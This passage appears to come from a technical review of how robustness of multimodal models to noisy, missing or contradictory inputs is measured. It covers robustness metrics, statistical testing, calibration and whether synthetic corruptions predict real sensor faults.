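Absolute robustness $\alpha$ is 1 minus the drop in accuracy, written as a fraction, and relative robustness $\rho$ is the share of clean accuracy that the model keeps. CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound falls from 65.5% to 35.5%, so its $\alpha$ is 0.70 and its $\rho$ is 0.54.

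Their AudioSet results show how misleading these scores can be. Accuracy there is mean average precision, and the noisy scores are averages over the fifteen corruptions at severity 5.

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Absolute robustness | Noisy ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | 49.9 | 32.0 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| UAVM | 47.6 | 31.9 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| AudioCLIP | 29.0 | 12.1 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| ImageBind | 18.4 | 10.0 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
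| Wav2CLIP | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

Wav2CLIP has the highest absolute robustness because its clean score is only 3.1 points, which limits how much it can lose. CAV-MAE has the lowest absolute robustness even though its noisy score is the best. Dividing the loss by the clean score reduces this distortion, but Wav2CLIP still ranks above AudioCLIP, whose noisy score is seven times as high.

A classifier that gave every clip the same label would score a perfect 1 on both measures, so they can mislead unless reported with the clean and noisy accuracies.

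### Mean corruption error, area and worst case

An average over corruptions treats a point lost on frost like a point lost on hiss, even if frost is much easier. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty by dividing a model's error rate $E_{s,c}$ by that of a fixed reference network:

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{100}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

Mean corruption error uses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as its reference. A score below 100 means a classifier makes fewer errors than AlexNet, averaged over corruptions. Audio-visual research has no agreed reference network, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same one.

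The worst case is the lowest accuracy on any corruption, $\min_c A_{c,s}$. The table compares it with the other summaries for four versions of CAV-MAE on VGGSound at severity 5. Three of the versions adapt to the test clips. The mean corruption error is calculated from Maharana and colleagues' per-corruption scores, with the unadapted model as the reference.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean corruption error | Worst corruption (%) |
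|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.5 | 100 | 17.3 |
| READ | 38.7 | 95.5 | 12.9 |
| EATA | 43.0 | 89.6 | 25.6 |
| AV2C | 44.1 | 87.7 | 21.2 |

READ beats the unadapted model on both averages but does worse under compression, which is the worst case for all four models. AV2C has the best averages, but EATA would be the safer choice for a device that might encounter heavy compression.

Mean corruption error also gives extra weight to corruptions that the reference handles well. READ's 17.9-point gain on Gaussian noise cuts its error ratio there by 22%, but its smaller 16.5-point loss on the underwater corruption raises the ratio there by 29%.

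The "worst" scores that Zhang and colleagues report are the lowest of several training runs, not the lowest across corruption types. For example, on MVSA at ε = 10, late fusion averages 55.2% and its worst run scores 47.8%.

For severities, the usual summary is the area under the accuracy–severity curve, scaled so that a model with constant accuracy $A$ scores $A$:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}}\int_0^{\sigma_{\max}} A(\sigma)\, d\sigma$$

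When a test covers only a few noise levels, one can join the scores with straight lines and divide the area under them by the range of ε. On MVSA, text alone scores 75.6%, 69.5% and 47.4% at ε = 0, 5 and 10, an area of 65.5. Static late fusion scores 76.9%, 63.5% and 55.2%, an area of 64.7. The nearly equal areas don't show that text alone scores higher at ε = 5 but lower at ε = 10.

The area also depends on how the designer spaced the levels. Lin and colleagues' benchmark for missing inputs has the same problem. It summarises results across many conditions by their mean, called competence, and their standard deviation, called resilience. The standard deviation depends on which conditions are included, and a model that guesses at random in all of them would look very stable.

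### Two meanings of "relative robustness"

In MULTIBENCH, Liang and colleagues use "relative robustness" for something quite different. They train on clean data, raise the test noise $\sigma$ from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and compare a model $f$ with a simple late-fusion baseline, LF:

$$\tau(f) = \int_0^1 \left[A_\sigma(f) - A_\sigma(\mathrm{LF})\right] d\sigma$$

This is the average number of points by which $f$ beats the baseline. Their effective robustness first shifts the baseline's curve up or down so that both curves start from the same clean accuracy:

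$$\tau_{\mathrm{eff}}(f) = \int_0^1 \left[A_\sigma(f) - \left(A_\sigma(\mathrm{LF}) + A_0(f) - A_0(\mathrm{LF})\right)\right] d\sigma$$

It is positive when $f$ loses accuracy more slowly than the baseline. The two scores differ by the gap in clean accuracy, $A_0(f) - A_0(\mathrm{LF})$.

Liang and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work on image classifiers, in which noise lowers one model's accuracy from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. By the definition that Maharana and colleagues use, the first is more robust, with a relative robustness of 0.94 against 0.84. By the MULTIBENCH definitions, the second has a relative robustness of +5.5 points and an effective robustness of −4.5 points, if the first model is the baseline and accuracy falls linearly with noise. The two papers also use $\rho$ differently, for relative robustness in one and effective robustness in the other.

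*Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) plots relative and effective robustness against clean accuracy for the MULTIBENCH models. Models with higher clean accuracy tend to have higher relative robustness and lower effective robustness, and very few are positive on both. Part of this pattern is probably arithmetic, because clean accuracy is itself a point on the curve that relative robustness measures. Every model should also end up near chance accuracy at complete noise, so a model that starts higher loses more accuracy.

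The meaning of $\sigma$ on the horizontal axis depends on the modality. For sound, it is the standard deviation of the added noise, while for text it can be the probability of replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Averaging across modalities therefore mixes scales with no common unit.

### A definition based on order

Chang and colleagues avoid a single number altogether. They define robustness to missing video by two conditions on a set of test conditions $\mathcal{T}$. The model $M_{AV}$ trained on sound and video must never make more errors than the same architecture trained on sound alone, $M_A$:

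$$\mathrm{WER}(M_{AV}, T) \le \mathrm{WER}(M_A, T) \quad \text{for all } T \in \mathcal{T}$$

More video must also never make it worse. If condition $T_j$ contains every frame that $T_i$ contains, then

$$\mathrm{WER}(M_{AV}, T_j) \le \mathrm{WER}(M_{AV}, T_i)$$

WER is the word error rate, but any measure of error would work. Some conditions cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a clip missing its first half and a clip missing its second half have the same number of frames, but neither contains the other's frames, so the definition allows any difference in error between them.

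Chang and colleagues found that earlier papers usually checked only part of this. One fused speech recogniser had an error rate of 20.5 with video and 24.0 without it, while its sound-only version had 21.5. A paper could truthfully report that video helps and that the fused model beats the sound-only one, but omit that the fused model does worse than the sound-only one when video is missing.

Their own results, with babble as loud as the speech, show how to apply the two conditions.

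| Word error rate by share of frames dropped | None | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 33.54 | 33.54 | 33.54 | 33.54 | 33.54 |
| Ordinary audio-visual | 24.96 | 24.95 | 25.08 | 25.90 | 35.51 |
| Trained with dropout of single frames | 27.58 | 27.11 | 26.51 | 27.56 | 32.54 |

The ordinary model gets worse as frames disappear, as it should. The improvement from 24.96 to 24.95 does not count, because Chang and colleagues treat two results as equal if either lies within the other's 95% confidence interval, here about ±0.35. The ordinary model is no worse than the sound-only model in four columns, but in the last it scores 35.51 against 33.54, where lower is better, so it is not robust.

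The model trained with frame dropout beats the sound-only model in every column. It fails the other condition because it makes fewer errors when an eighth of the frames are missing than when none are.

The same reasoning extends to noise if each severity level is a stronger version of the previous one. When either input can fail, the fused model has to match the better unimodal baseline in every cell of the grid. Late fusion on MVSA fails this requirement at ε = 5, where the text-only model scores higher. CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound falls as more inputs are damaged, but nobody scored its unimodal baselines on those clips, so only half of the definition can be tested.

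A model can pass the test without being good. One that ignores the video completely passes, and so does the cascade that Chang and colleagues trained in two passes, although it makes more errors than the ordinary model when the video is complete. Papers should therefore report the test result alongside the accuracies.

### Training seed, noise draw and test samples

Repeating an experiment changes the score for several reasons, and an error bar means little unless the paper says which of them it covers.

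The training seed sets the network's starting values and the order of the training clips. Researchers can see its effect by training the same method several times with different seeds. This effect matters for a claim about a method, since other people will train their own copies, but not for a claim about one released model.

The noise draw is the particular grain or stretch of babble that the software adds to each clip. Scoring one trained model on several copies of the clips, each with a different draw, measures how much the draw affects the score.

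The test samples are the clips that happened to end up in the test split. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent clips, the 95% interval is about

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Unadapted CAV-MAE gets 58.5% right on the 3,111 Kinetics-Sounds clips with rain. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.585 \times 0.415 / 3111} \approx 0.0088$, so the 95% confidence interval is ±1.7 points. On MVSA's 519 pairs, a score of 61.3% has a 95% interval of ±4.2 points.

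CAV-MAE averages 58.2% over all fifteen corruptions. This average covers 46,665 predictions, but using that number in the interval formula would be wrong because the predictions come from the same 3,111 clips, and a clip that is hard under rain is often hard under snow. The interval for the average is between ±0.4 and ±1.7 points, and a more precise figure requires the per-clip results.

More training runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. Suppose a method's score on MVSA has a standard deviation of 2.1 points between training runs and 1 point between noise draws. Averaging over five runs and three noisy copies of the test set reduces these to about 0.9 and 0.6 points. The standard error from testing on 519 pairs stays at about 2.1 points, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the test samples.

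### Paired tests and the paired bootstrap

Comparing two models is easier than pinning down either score, provided both models label the same noisy files. Clips that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If $b$ clips are right for model A alone and $c$ are right for model B alone, then

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and a value beyond about ±2 is unlikely if the models are equally good.

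Since 2023, published accuracy on MVSA's noisiest setting has risen by about 2.5 points, or 13 of 519 pairs. If only one of the old and new models is right on 61 pairs, split 37 to 24 in favor of the new one, then $z = 13/\sqrt{61} \approx 1.7$, and two equally good models would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. If only one is right on just 25 pairs, split 19 to 6, then $z$ is 2.6 and the gain is probably real. Both cases give the same accuracies, so a reader needs the individual predictions to tell which applies.

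McNemar's test works for accuracy on one noisy copy. The paired bootstrap handles almost any score, including mean average precision, relative robustness or the difference between two drops:

1. List the test clips, with both models' outputs for each clip in every cell of the grid.
2. Draw $n$ clips from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
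3. Compute both models' scores on this new list, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

In the MVSA example, the interval for the gain would be roughly −0.4 to 5.4 points with 61 disagreements and 0.6 to 4.4 points with 25.

A tester who draws a clip must include all its noisy versions. Otherwise, the procedure wrongly treats the 46,665 predictions as independent. If several clips show the same actor, the tester should draw actors instead of clips. AVROBUSTBENCH's kitchen data come from only 205 videos, so there the tester should draw videos.

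This bootstrap accounts only for variation from the choice of test samples. To include variation between training runs, each repetition can also draw at random from the trained copies of each method, although five copies give only a rough estimate of that variation.

Chang and colleagues compare separate intervals, which is a rougher method. If two independent results each have an interval of ±0.43, the interval for their difference is ±0.61, so their rule would sometimes treat a chance gap as real. Their models share test clips, which usually makes the true interval for the difference smaller, and a paired test would settle whether a gap is real.

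Comparing six methods with a baseline on fifteen corruptions takes 90 tests, and at the 5% level four or five of them would come out significant on average even if no method differed from the baseline. Researchers should name one main comparison before testing and treat the others as descriptive.

### Nineteen fusion methods, retested

Rheude and colleagues surveyed papers that proposed recent multimodal fusion methods. Of the papers, 82% reported unimodal baselines, 21% gave error bars and 11% used cross-validation. None reported a significance test, and none tuned the settings of all the methods it compared.

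They then reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on nine datasets, with 2,199 to 488,131 samples and 2 to 23 modalities. They gave each method 100 tuning runs, starting from the settings that 500 runs had found for the plain baseline. They used the same five-fold split by person as in their CREMA-D retest.

An ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence from five-fold cross-validation. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their samples, so the five differences between two methods are not independent. Rheude and colleagues set the correlation between folds at 0.2, which makes the standard error of the average difference about 1.5 times as large as it would be if the folds were independent.

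Their Bayesian model treats the nine datasets as draws from a wider population and estimates how two methods would compare on a new dataset. There are three possible outcomes: method A is better by more than one percentage point, method B is better by more than one point, or the two are within one point of each other and count as equivalent. The researchers report how often each outcome is the most likely one across plausible settings of the model's parameters. Because equivalence is one of the outcomes, they can conclude that two methods are equally good, whereas a significance test can only fail to find a difference.

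| Method against the plain baseline | Method better | Equivalent | Baseline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Mamba | 30% | 67% | 3% |
| MMPareto | 19% | 67% | 13% |
| ARL | 23% | 47% | 30% |
| PDF | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| AUG | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Best single modality | 41% | 6% | 53% |

No method reliably beat the baseline. Coupled Mamba came closest, with an average lead of 0.6 points, but it took 17 times as long to train on one medical dataset. In the last row, the plain baseline has little better than even odds of beating the best single modality. Fusion did help on the largest dataset, the UK Biobank health study with 23 modalities. The baseline scored 0.796 there and the best single modality scored 0.756, where 0.5 is chance.

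Narrowing the band to ±0.5 points raises Coupled Mamba's chance of being better from 30% to 64%, and widening it to ±2 points lowers that chance to 4%. The estimated lead stays at 0.6 points. Whether the method counts as an improvement therefore depends on whether a gain of half a point matters, and researchers should decide that before they see the results.

Rheude and colleagues tested complete data and missing inputs, but not noise. Their study weakens the claim that dynamic methods such as PDF are better in general, but such a method could still score higher than others on grainy photographs even if it scores lower on clean data. The scores of dynamic methods on noisy data need to be tested in the same way, and nobody has yet done so on this scale.

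### Does confidence fall when accuracy falls?

A classifier that becomes less accurate in fog is easier to live with if it also becomes less sure of itself, because the system can then ask a person or ignore the camera. A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

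$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is always at least the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, so it can be bounded from those two numbers alone. If noise lowers a model's accuracy from 66% to 36% but its average confidence only from 70% to 62%, its ECE under noise is at least 26 points.

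*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measured expected calibration error (ECE) in four models that take in text, video and sound together. With all three inputs corrupted, the average ECE rose from 5.8 to 10.5 points, and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17% to 32%. This share understates the practical change because the number of wrong answers also grows. If accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, for example, confident errors would rise from about 3 to about 16 in every 100 answers. The models stated their confidence as low, medium or high, so the ECE uses only three bins and might differ if calculated from the models' internal probabilities.

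Calibration alone is not enough. A classifier that is right 36% of the time and always reports 36% confidence has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. It is useful to also report accuracy on, for example, the most confident half of the predictions.

Methods that weight each modality by its estimated reliability need a similar check, because a weight that stays high on ruined data is also misplaced confidence. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) did this for a medical model that combines laboratory tests, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). As the laboratory data went from clean to severely corrupted, their average reliability weight fell from 0.37 to 0.11, as intended. The ECG's weight fell from 0.45 to 0.36 under moderate corruption but rose to 0.51 under severe corruption, while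 the model's predictions got worse. A test with only mild noise would have missed this rise. The paper warns against reading the weight as a calibrated score for corruption.

### A minimal results table

A reader can check most of the points above from one small table per dataset. The invented scores below are for a test set of 14,046 clips and are averaged over corruptions at a stated severity.

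| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Sound noisy | Picture noisy | Both noisy | Worst corruption, both noisy | Mean confidence, both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused model | 66.0 | 51.0 | 55.5 | 36.0 | 18.0 (compression) | 58 |
| Sound alone | 55.0 | 27.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 | 9.0 (hiss) | 49 |
| Picture alone | 46.0 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 16.0 (compression) | 41 |
| Fused minus best single | +11.0 ± 0.9 | +5.0 ± 0.9 | +0.5 ± 0.9 | +3.0 ± 0.9 | +2.0 ± 0.9 | – |

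The baselines need little extra computation, since the sound classifier's score cannot change when only the picture is noisy. The bottom row gives the paired differences with their 95% intervals, which show that the fused model does no better than sound alone when the picture is noisy. The confidence column shows 58% confidence for a model that is 36% accurate.

The paper should state under the table how many test clips, training runs and noisy copies it used, and which of these the intervals account for. An appendix can give the accuracy for every corruption and severity, so that readers can calculate relative robustness, mean corruption error or an area under the curve using whichever definition they prefer.

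## Do results on synthetic noise hold for real sensors and newer models?

Researchers have produced nearly all the noisy scores in this field by corrupting clean recordings with software, so the scores may not hold for real faults such as a scratched lens. A synthetic test might predict how much accuracy a model will lose on the real fault, or only which of several models will do best. Most researchers who have checked synthetic tests against real images have compared only the rankings of the models.

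### Real blur, real cameras and real weather

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares scores on synthetic corruptions with scores on natural changes, such as frames from videos. Good classifiers tend to do well on every test, so raw scores on almost any test would seem to predict scores on natural changes. The researchers therefore used ordinary classifiers to fit a line that predicts accuracy on the changed images from clean accuracy, then measured how far other classifiers lay above or below it. If ordinary classifiers with 76% clean accuracy score about 40% on the changed images, a classifier with the same clean accuracy that scores 45% on them has an "effective robustness" of 5 points.

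On this measure, no synthetic corruption correlated strongly with every natural change. Brightness, colour saturation, Gaussian blur and defocus blur did better than some others.

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) answers this criticism with 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, an online photo library. Larger networks, self-attention, pretraining and varied augmentation all helped on both ImageNet-C and the real blur. This result conflicts with the 2020 study less than it seems to. Blur was among the better predictors in that study, and many of the natural changes it covered, such as a chair seen from an odd angle, were not sensor faults, so synthetic noise doesn't imitate them. But the Flickr photographs are evidence only about blur, and *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict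 natural robustness much better than others.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested physical camera settings. They showed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with the lamps on or off and with different light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images, each with a known label and the original photograph for comparison. They then fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways.

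| Fine-tuning data | Originals (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Recaptured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped photographs | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with basic digital changes such as colour jitter | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with DeepAugment and AugMix added | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropped, resized and flipped photographs, half of them recaptured | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

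Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised the ImageNet-C score by 5.7 points but lowered the score on real camera images by 1.3, so a developer relying on ImageNet-C would have chosen the recipe that scored worse on this camera. The 1.3-point loss is small for a test built from 1,000 originals, so it is safer to conclude only that the large synthetic gain did not transfer. In another table of the same paper, a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 61.4% on the recaptured images, against 50.2% for a plain ResNet-50. The augmented network also had a larger pretraining set, which may explain the difference.

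The gain from training on recaptured images is also overstated, because the training and test images come from the same room and the same screen, which emits light, unlike most objects. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.

For weather, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. It scored each model on fifteen synthetic corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

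| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that the synthetic average is a reliable stand-in for real conditions is too generous for night driving. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a synthetic corruption doesn't necessarily have the same effect as the real condition it is named after. The paper's correlation of 0.76 probably overstates how well the synthetic tests measure robustness, because it uses raw scores, which also reflect each model's general skill.

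### Simulated rooms and real microphones

Speech researchers have made closer comparisons. *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) compared recordings of four people speaking 272 sentences in an apartment with simulated versions. The simulations added the apartment's echoes, measured for each speaking position, to studio recordings of the same people repeating the sentences. One recogniser's word error rate was 39.8% on the real recordings and 41.1% on the simulated ones. Across two recognisers and three microphone set-ups, error rates were 1.0 to 2.5 points higher on the simulated recordings, and the ranking was the same.

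Results from less realistic simulations hold up less well on real recordings. *Overview Of The 2023 Icassp Sp Clarity Challenge* (2023) describes a contest for hearing-aid software in which five teams beat the baseline on simulated sound. Four still beat it on measured recordings, but by much less. The drop may have occurred because people speak differently to a distant microphone than to a close one, or because the simulated noise sources radiated equally in all directions while the real loudspeakers did not. The organisers had not determined which difference was responsible.

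*RealMAN* (2024), which introduced a dataset of real microphone-array recordings, found that randomly shifting the assumed microphone positions during training was very effective on simulated tests but helped only slightly on real ones.

White noise is a particularly weak substitute for background sound. In *NOPE-HYPE*, Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned Whisper, a speech model, to translate English speech into Hindi. Its word error rate was 57.2% after training on clean speech and 62.7% after training with Gaussian noise. Training with recorded noise from twelve environments gave 55.6%, and artificial noise fitted to such recordings gave 55.5%. The fitted noise copied each place's frequency spectrum, changes in loudness and clicks, and added chatter. With another speech model, copying the spectrum alone gave a noisy-test error rate of 46.5%, against 44.6% for the full simulation.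 These results concern training noise, but a test that used only white noise would leave out the same features.

### Missing recordings of broken sensors

There is much less evidence on sensor faults than on weather and room acoustics. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed work on cameras, laser scanners and radar and found that public datasets for difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather, while hardware, calibration, firmware and combined faults are rare. Their toolkit simulates 94 kinds of fault, but they show only visual examples of its output and don't compare it with data from broken sensors.

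*Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (2026) lists two datasets with real degradation, WoodScape, which has images from dirty fisheye lenses with labeled dirt, and RADIATE, which has driving sequences in bad weather. The dirt in WoodScape affects only one modality, so the dataset cannot show whether a second sensor makes up for the first. The main audio-visual noise tests, including AVROBUSTBENCH and RobustA, add corruption in software. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), which fuses a camera with a laser scanner, leaves tests on a real vehicle to future work. It is therefore still unknown how well fusion scores under simulated faults predict scores when a sensor has really failed.

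Synthetic faults remain useful because they are easy to produce and repeat, and each corrupted sample has an exact clean counterpart. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), which presents a driving dataset with simulated occlusions, also argues for them because very few real datasets allow controlled, repeatable damage to several sensors. Software can also simulate rare faults, such as one that happens once in ten thousand hours.

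Synthetic noise tests are less controlled than they look. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its Gaussian noise images also have slight compression damage. A severity level also sets only how much noise the software adds, while real faults interact with equipment and people. In Baek and colleagues' experiment, a plain ResNet-50 scored 86.3% on the original images and 32.2% when the camera set the exposure automatically. It averaged 50.2% over all manual settings and reached 80.1% with the best one, although they picked that setting using the test images. Software that adds noise to a finished photograph cannot reproduce the effect of a bad automatic exposure.

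### Large models with damaged pictures and sound

Most classifiers in the fusion literature are small networks trained for one task. Many people now use large language models that also accept pictures, sound or video, and the language part may be able to fill in what noise or a sensor fault hides.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven open vision-language models on multiple-choice questions under 133 kinds and strengths of image change. Most mild changes lowered accuracy by a point or less. The large drops came from a few operations that move or resample pixels. On MMBench, a set of visual questions, strong upsampling and similar distortions lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. A mild "glass blur", which distorts the image as rough glass does, lowered it by 8.1 points on average, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6.

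To allow for questions that a model can answer without looking, Saxena and colleagues divide the loss by what the picture contributed:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}}$$

On MMBench, the picture adds 46.7 points of accuracy on average, and strong upsampling destroys 65.6% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions, the picture adds only 11.9 points. For one model there, Qwen3-VL-4B, two strong distortions destroyed more than 100% of the gain, so the model did worse with the damaged picture than with none. But the picture added only 7.1 points for that model, or about 38 of the 532 questions, so a handful of answers can change this percentage a lot.

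Models that take in text, video and sound together lose more accuracy to noise. *Modality Fault Lines* tested fourteen of them on 273 questions. Heavy visual noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the six proprietary models and 11.3 points for the eight open ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate on clean inputs, fell from 84.2% to 73.6%. Defocus blur and low resolution had almost no effect. Muting or removing part of the sound lowered most models' accuracy by 4 to 11 points, while distorting it had little effect.

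Noise looks worse here than in Saxena and colleagues' test, and blur looks milder. The two sets of results do not directly conflict, because the strength scales have no common unit and defocus blur differs from glass blur. *Modality Fault Lines* also discarded damaged clips that people could no longer interpret. At the highest severity, this removed 36% of the sound and picture variants, including 83% of the occluded ones. The remaining clips are probably easier than average, so the losses from occlusion and muting are likely underestimated.

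The effects of damaging both image and text were again not simply additive. Under heavy visual noise, all fourteen models did worse with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. This may be because models rely less on obviously broken text and more on the image, but the experiment does not test that.

*When Silence Matters* (2025) tested audio-language models on text problems paired with irrelevant audio. Noise and environmental sounds disrupted the answers, especially when they were longer or louder, and silence disrupted them too. Telling the models to ignore the audio didn't work. Sampling several answers and combining them made the output more stable but required more computation. A test that replaces the sound with silence may therefore measure the disruption caused by silence as well as the effect of losing the sound.

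*Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (2026) points out that language models usually treat all video frames as equally reliable. It proposes choosing frames by image quality as well as relevance to the question. A quality check like this would probably accept a frozen frame, since it can still be sharp.

### Contradictory inputs are a different test

Some tests replace one input, such as the soundtrack, with content from another clip. This gives the model clear evidence for a wrong answer, whereas noise hides evidence, so scores from the two kinds of test should not be averaged together.

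Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) built 255 questions for *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* about subjects such as a barking dog, each recognisable from video, sound or text alone. They then replaced inputs with those of another subject. Across ten models, replacing the text lowered scores by 19.5 points on average, replacing the video lowered them by 6.1, and replacing the sound had almost no effect. People recognised the subjects about equally well from each input, so the gap shows how much the models rely on text. The results do not show how the models would perform with a noisy microphone.

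Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, studied the internal features of Qwen2.5-Omni while it described videos with swapped soundtracks. Its descriptions of the sound scored 23% for accuracy, compared with 60% with the original soundtracks. Yet the researchers could decode the correct sounds from those features about 61% of the time. When they stopped the deeper layers from attending to the picture, the model described the sound better. The model had encoded the sound but the picture overrode it, so a cleaner microphone would not have helped.

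The video benchmark *INFACT* (2026) tests fourteen models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, with poor image quality and with corrupted evidence, such as false captions inserted into the video. The corrupted evidence reduced the stability of the answers more than the poor image quality did.

### Did larger models and more data buy robustness?

Baek and colleagues' recaptured photographs allow a rough comparison of similarly sized networks trained on different data. The last column averages over the manual camera settings.

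| Network | Parameters | Training images | Originals (%) | Recaptured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | ImageNet, about 1.3 million | 92.0 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP-b | 87 million | About 2 billion from the web | 94.3 | 71.0 |
| DINOv2-b | 90 million | 142 million, curated | 93.6 | 73.9 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | About 2 billion from the web | 94.7 | 77.6 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 142 million, curated | 94.7 | 79.6 |

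Among networks of nearly the same size, those trained on more data gain 5.4 and 8.3 points on the recaptured images but only about 2 points on the originals, so much of the benefit is robustness rather than general accuracy. The curated collection gives better results than one about fourteen times as large, so the amount of data alone does not explain the benefit. The networks were also trained in different ways, using labels, captions or images alone, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

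More training data may help simply because it already contains the corruptions used in tests. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests this is why vision-language models tolerate many common corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a large training collection and easily found web photographs with the same noise, blur and compression as ImageNet-C. They then made six distortions that hardly occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off among strong models, but scores on the new distortions varied widely.

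This supports the view that ImageNet-C now tests faults that models have already seen in training, but it does not prove that this exposure caused the high scores. Li and colleagues made their strongest distortions severe enough to reduce people or a standard network to guessing, which lowers scores whatever the training data contained. The best models also matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on these unfamiliar images, so they had learned more than how to handle known faults. Removing blurred photographs from the training data and retraining the model would test the effect of exposure more directly.

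Larger multimodal language models are not always more robust. Saxena and colleagues found that mean corruption error fell with size in the Qwen3-VL family, from 77.5 to 70.8 to 62.9. In the InternVL3.5 family, it was 98.3 for the smallest model, 81.2 for the middle one and 92.0 for the largest. The largest Qwen model also had a bigger worst-case drop than the smallest, at 29.4 points against 26.3. *Modality Fault Lines* found that visual noise lowered accuracy by 15.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni and 9.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter version. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 15.6 points, more than the 11.9 lost by the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 273 questions, a single accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±5 points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

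*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of fourteen corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

Changing the training method can improve robustness without a larger model. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) masked some of a model's internal image features during training, or added Gaussian noise to them, and trained the model to recover the clean ones. On test images with moderate or severe noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, models trained this way were more accurate than ordinarily trained ones and lost less accuracy.

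### Checking a synthetic split with a few hundred real recordings

A developer can test the simulation without collecting a full benchmark of real faults. The best way is to mount a faulty device beside a good one so that both record the same events. Another way is to play the clean test clips on a screen and a loudspeaker and record them with the faulty device, much as Baek and colleagues did with photographs. Replay matches each faulty recording exactly to a clean clip and keeps the labels, but it flattens the scene and changes how the sound reaches the microphone.

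Three hundred clips from fifteen faulty devices are more useful than three hundred from one, because one cracked lens gives only one pattern of cracks. For each device, the developer measures the fault, such as the width of the blur on a printed chart or the noise level in a silent room, and then simulates a fault of the same strength on the good recording. Every model gets three scores on the same events, as in this invented example.

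| Accuracy (%) | Good recording | Simulated fault | Real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 66 | 50 | 41 |
| Model Y | 63 | 47 | 45 |

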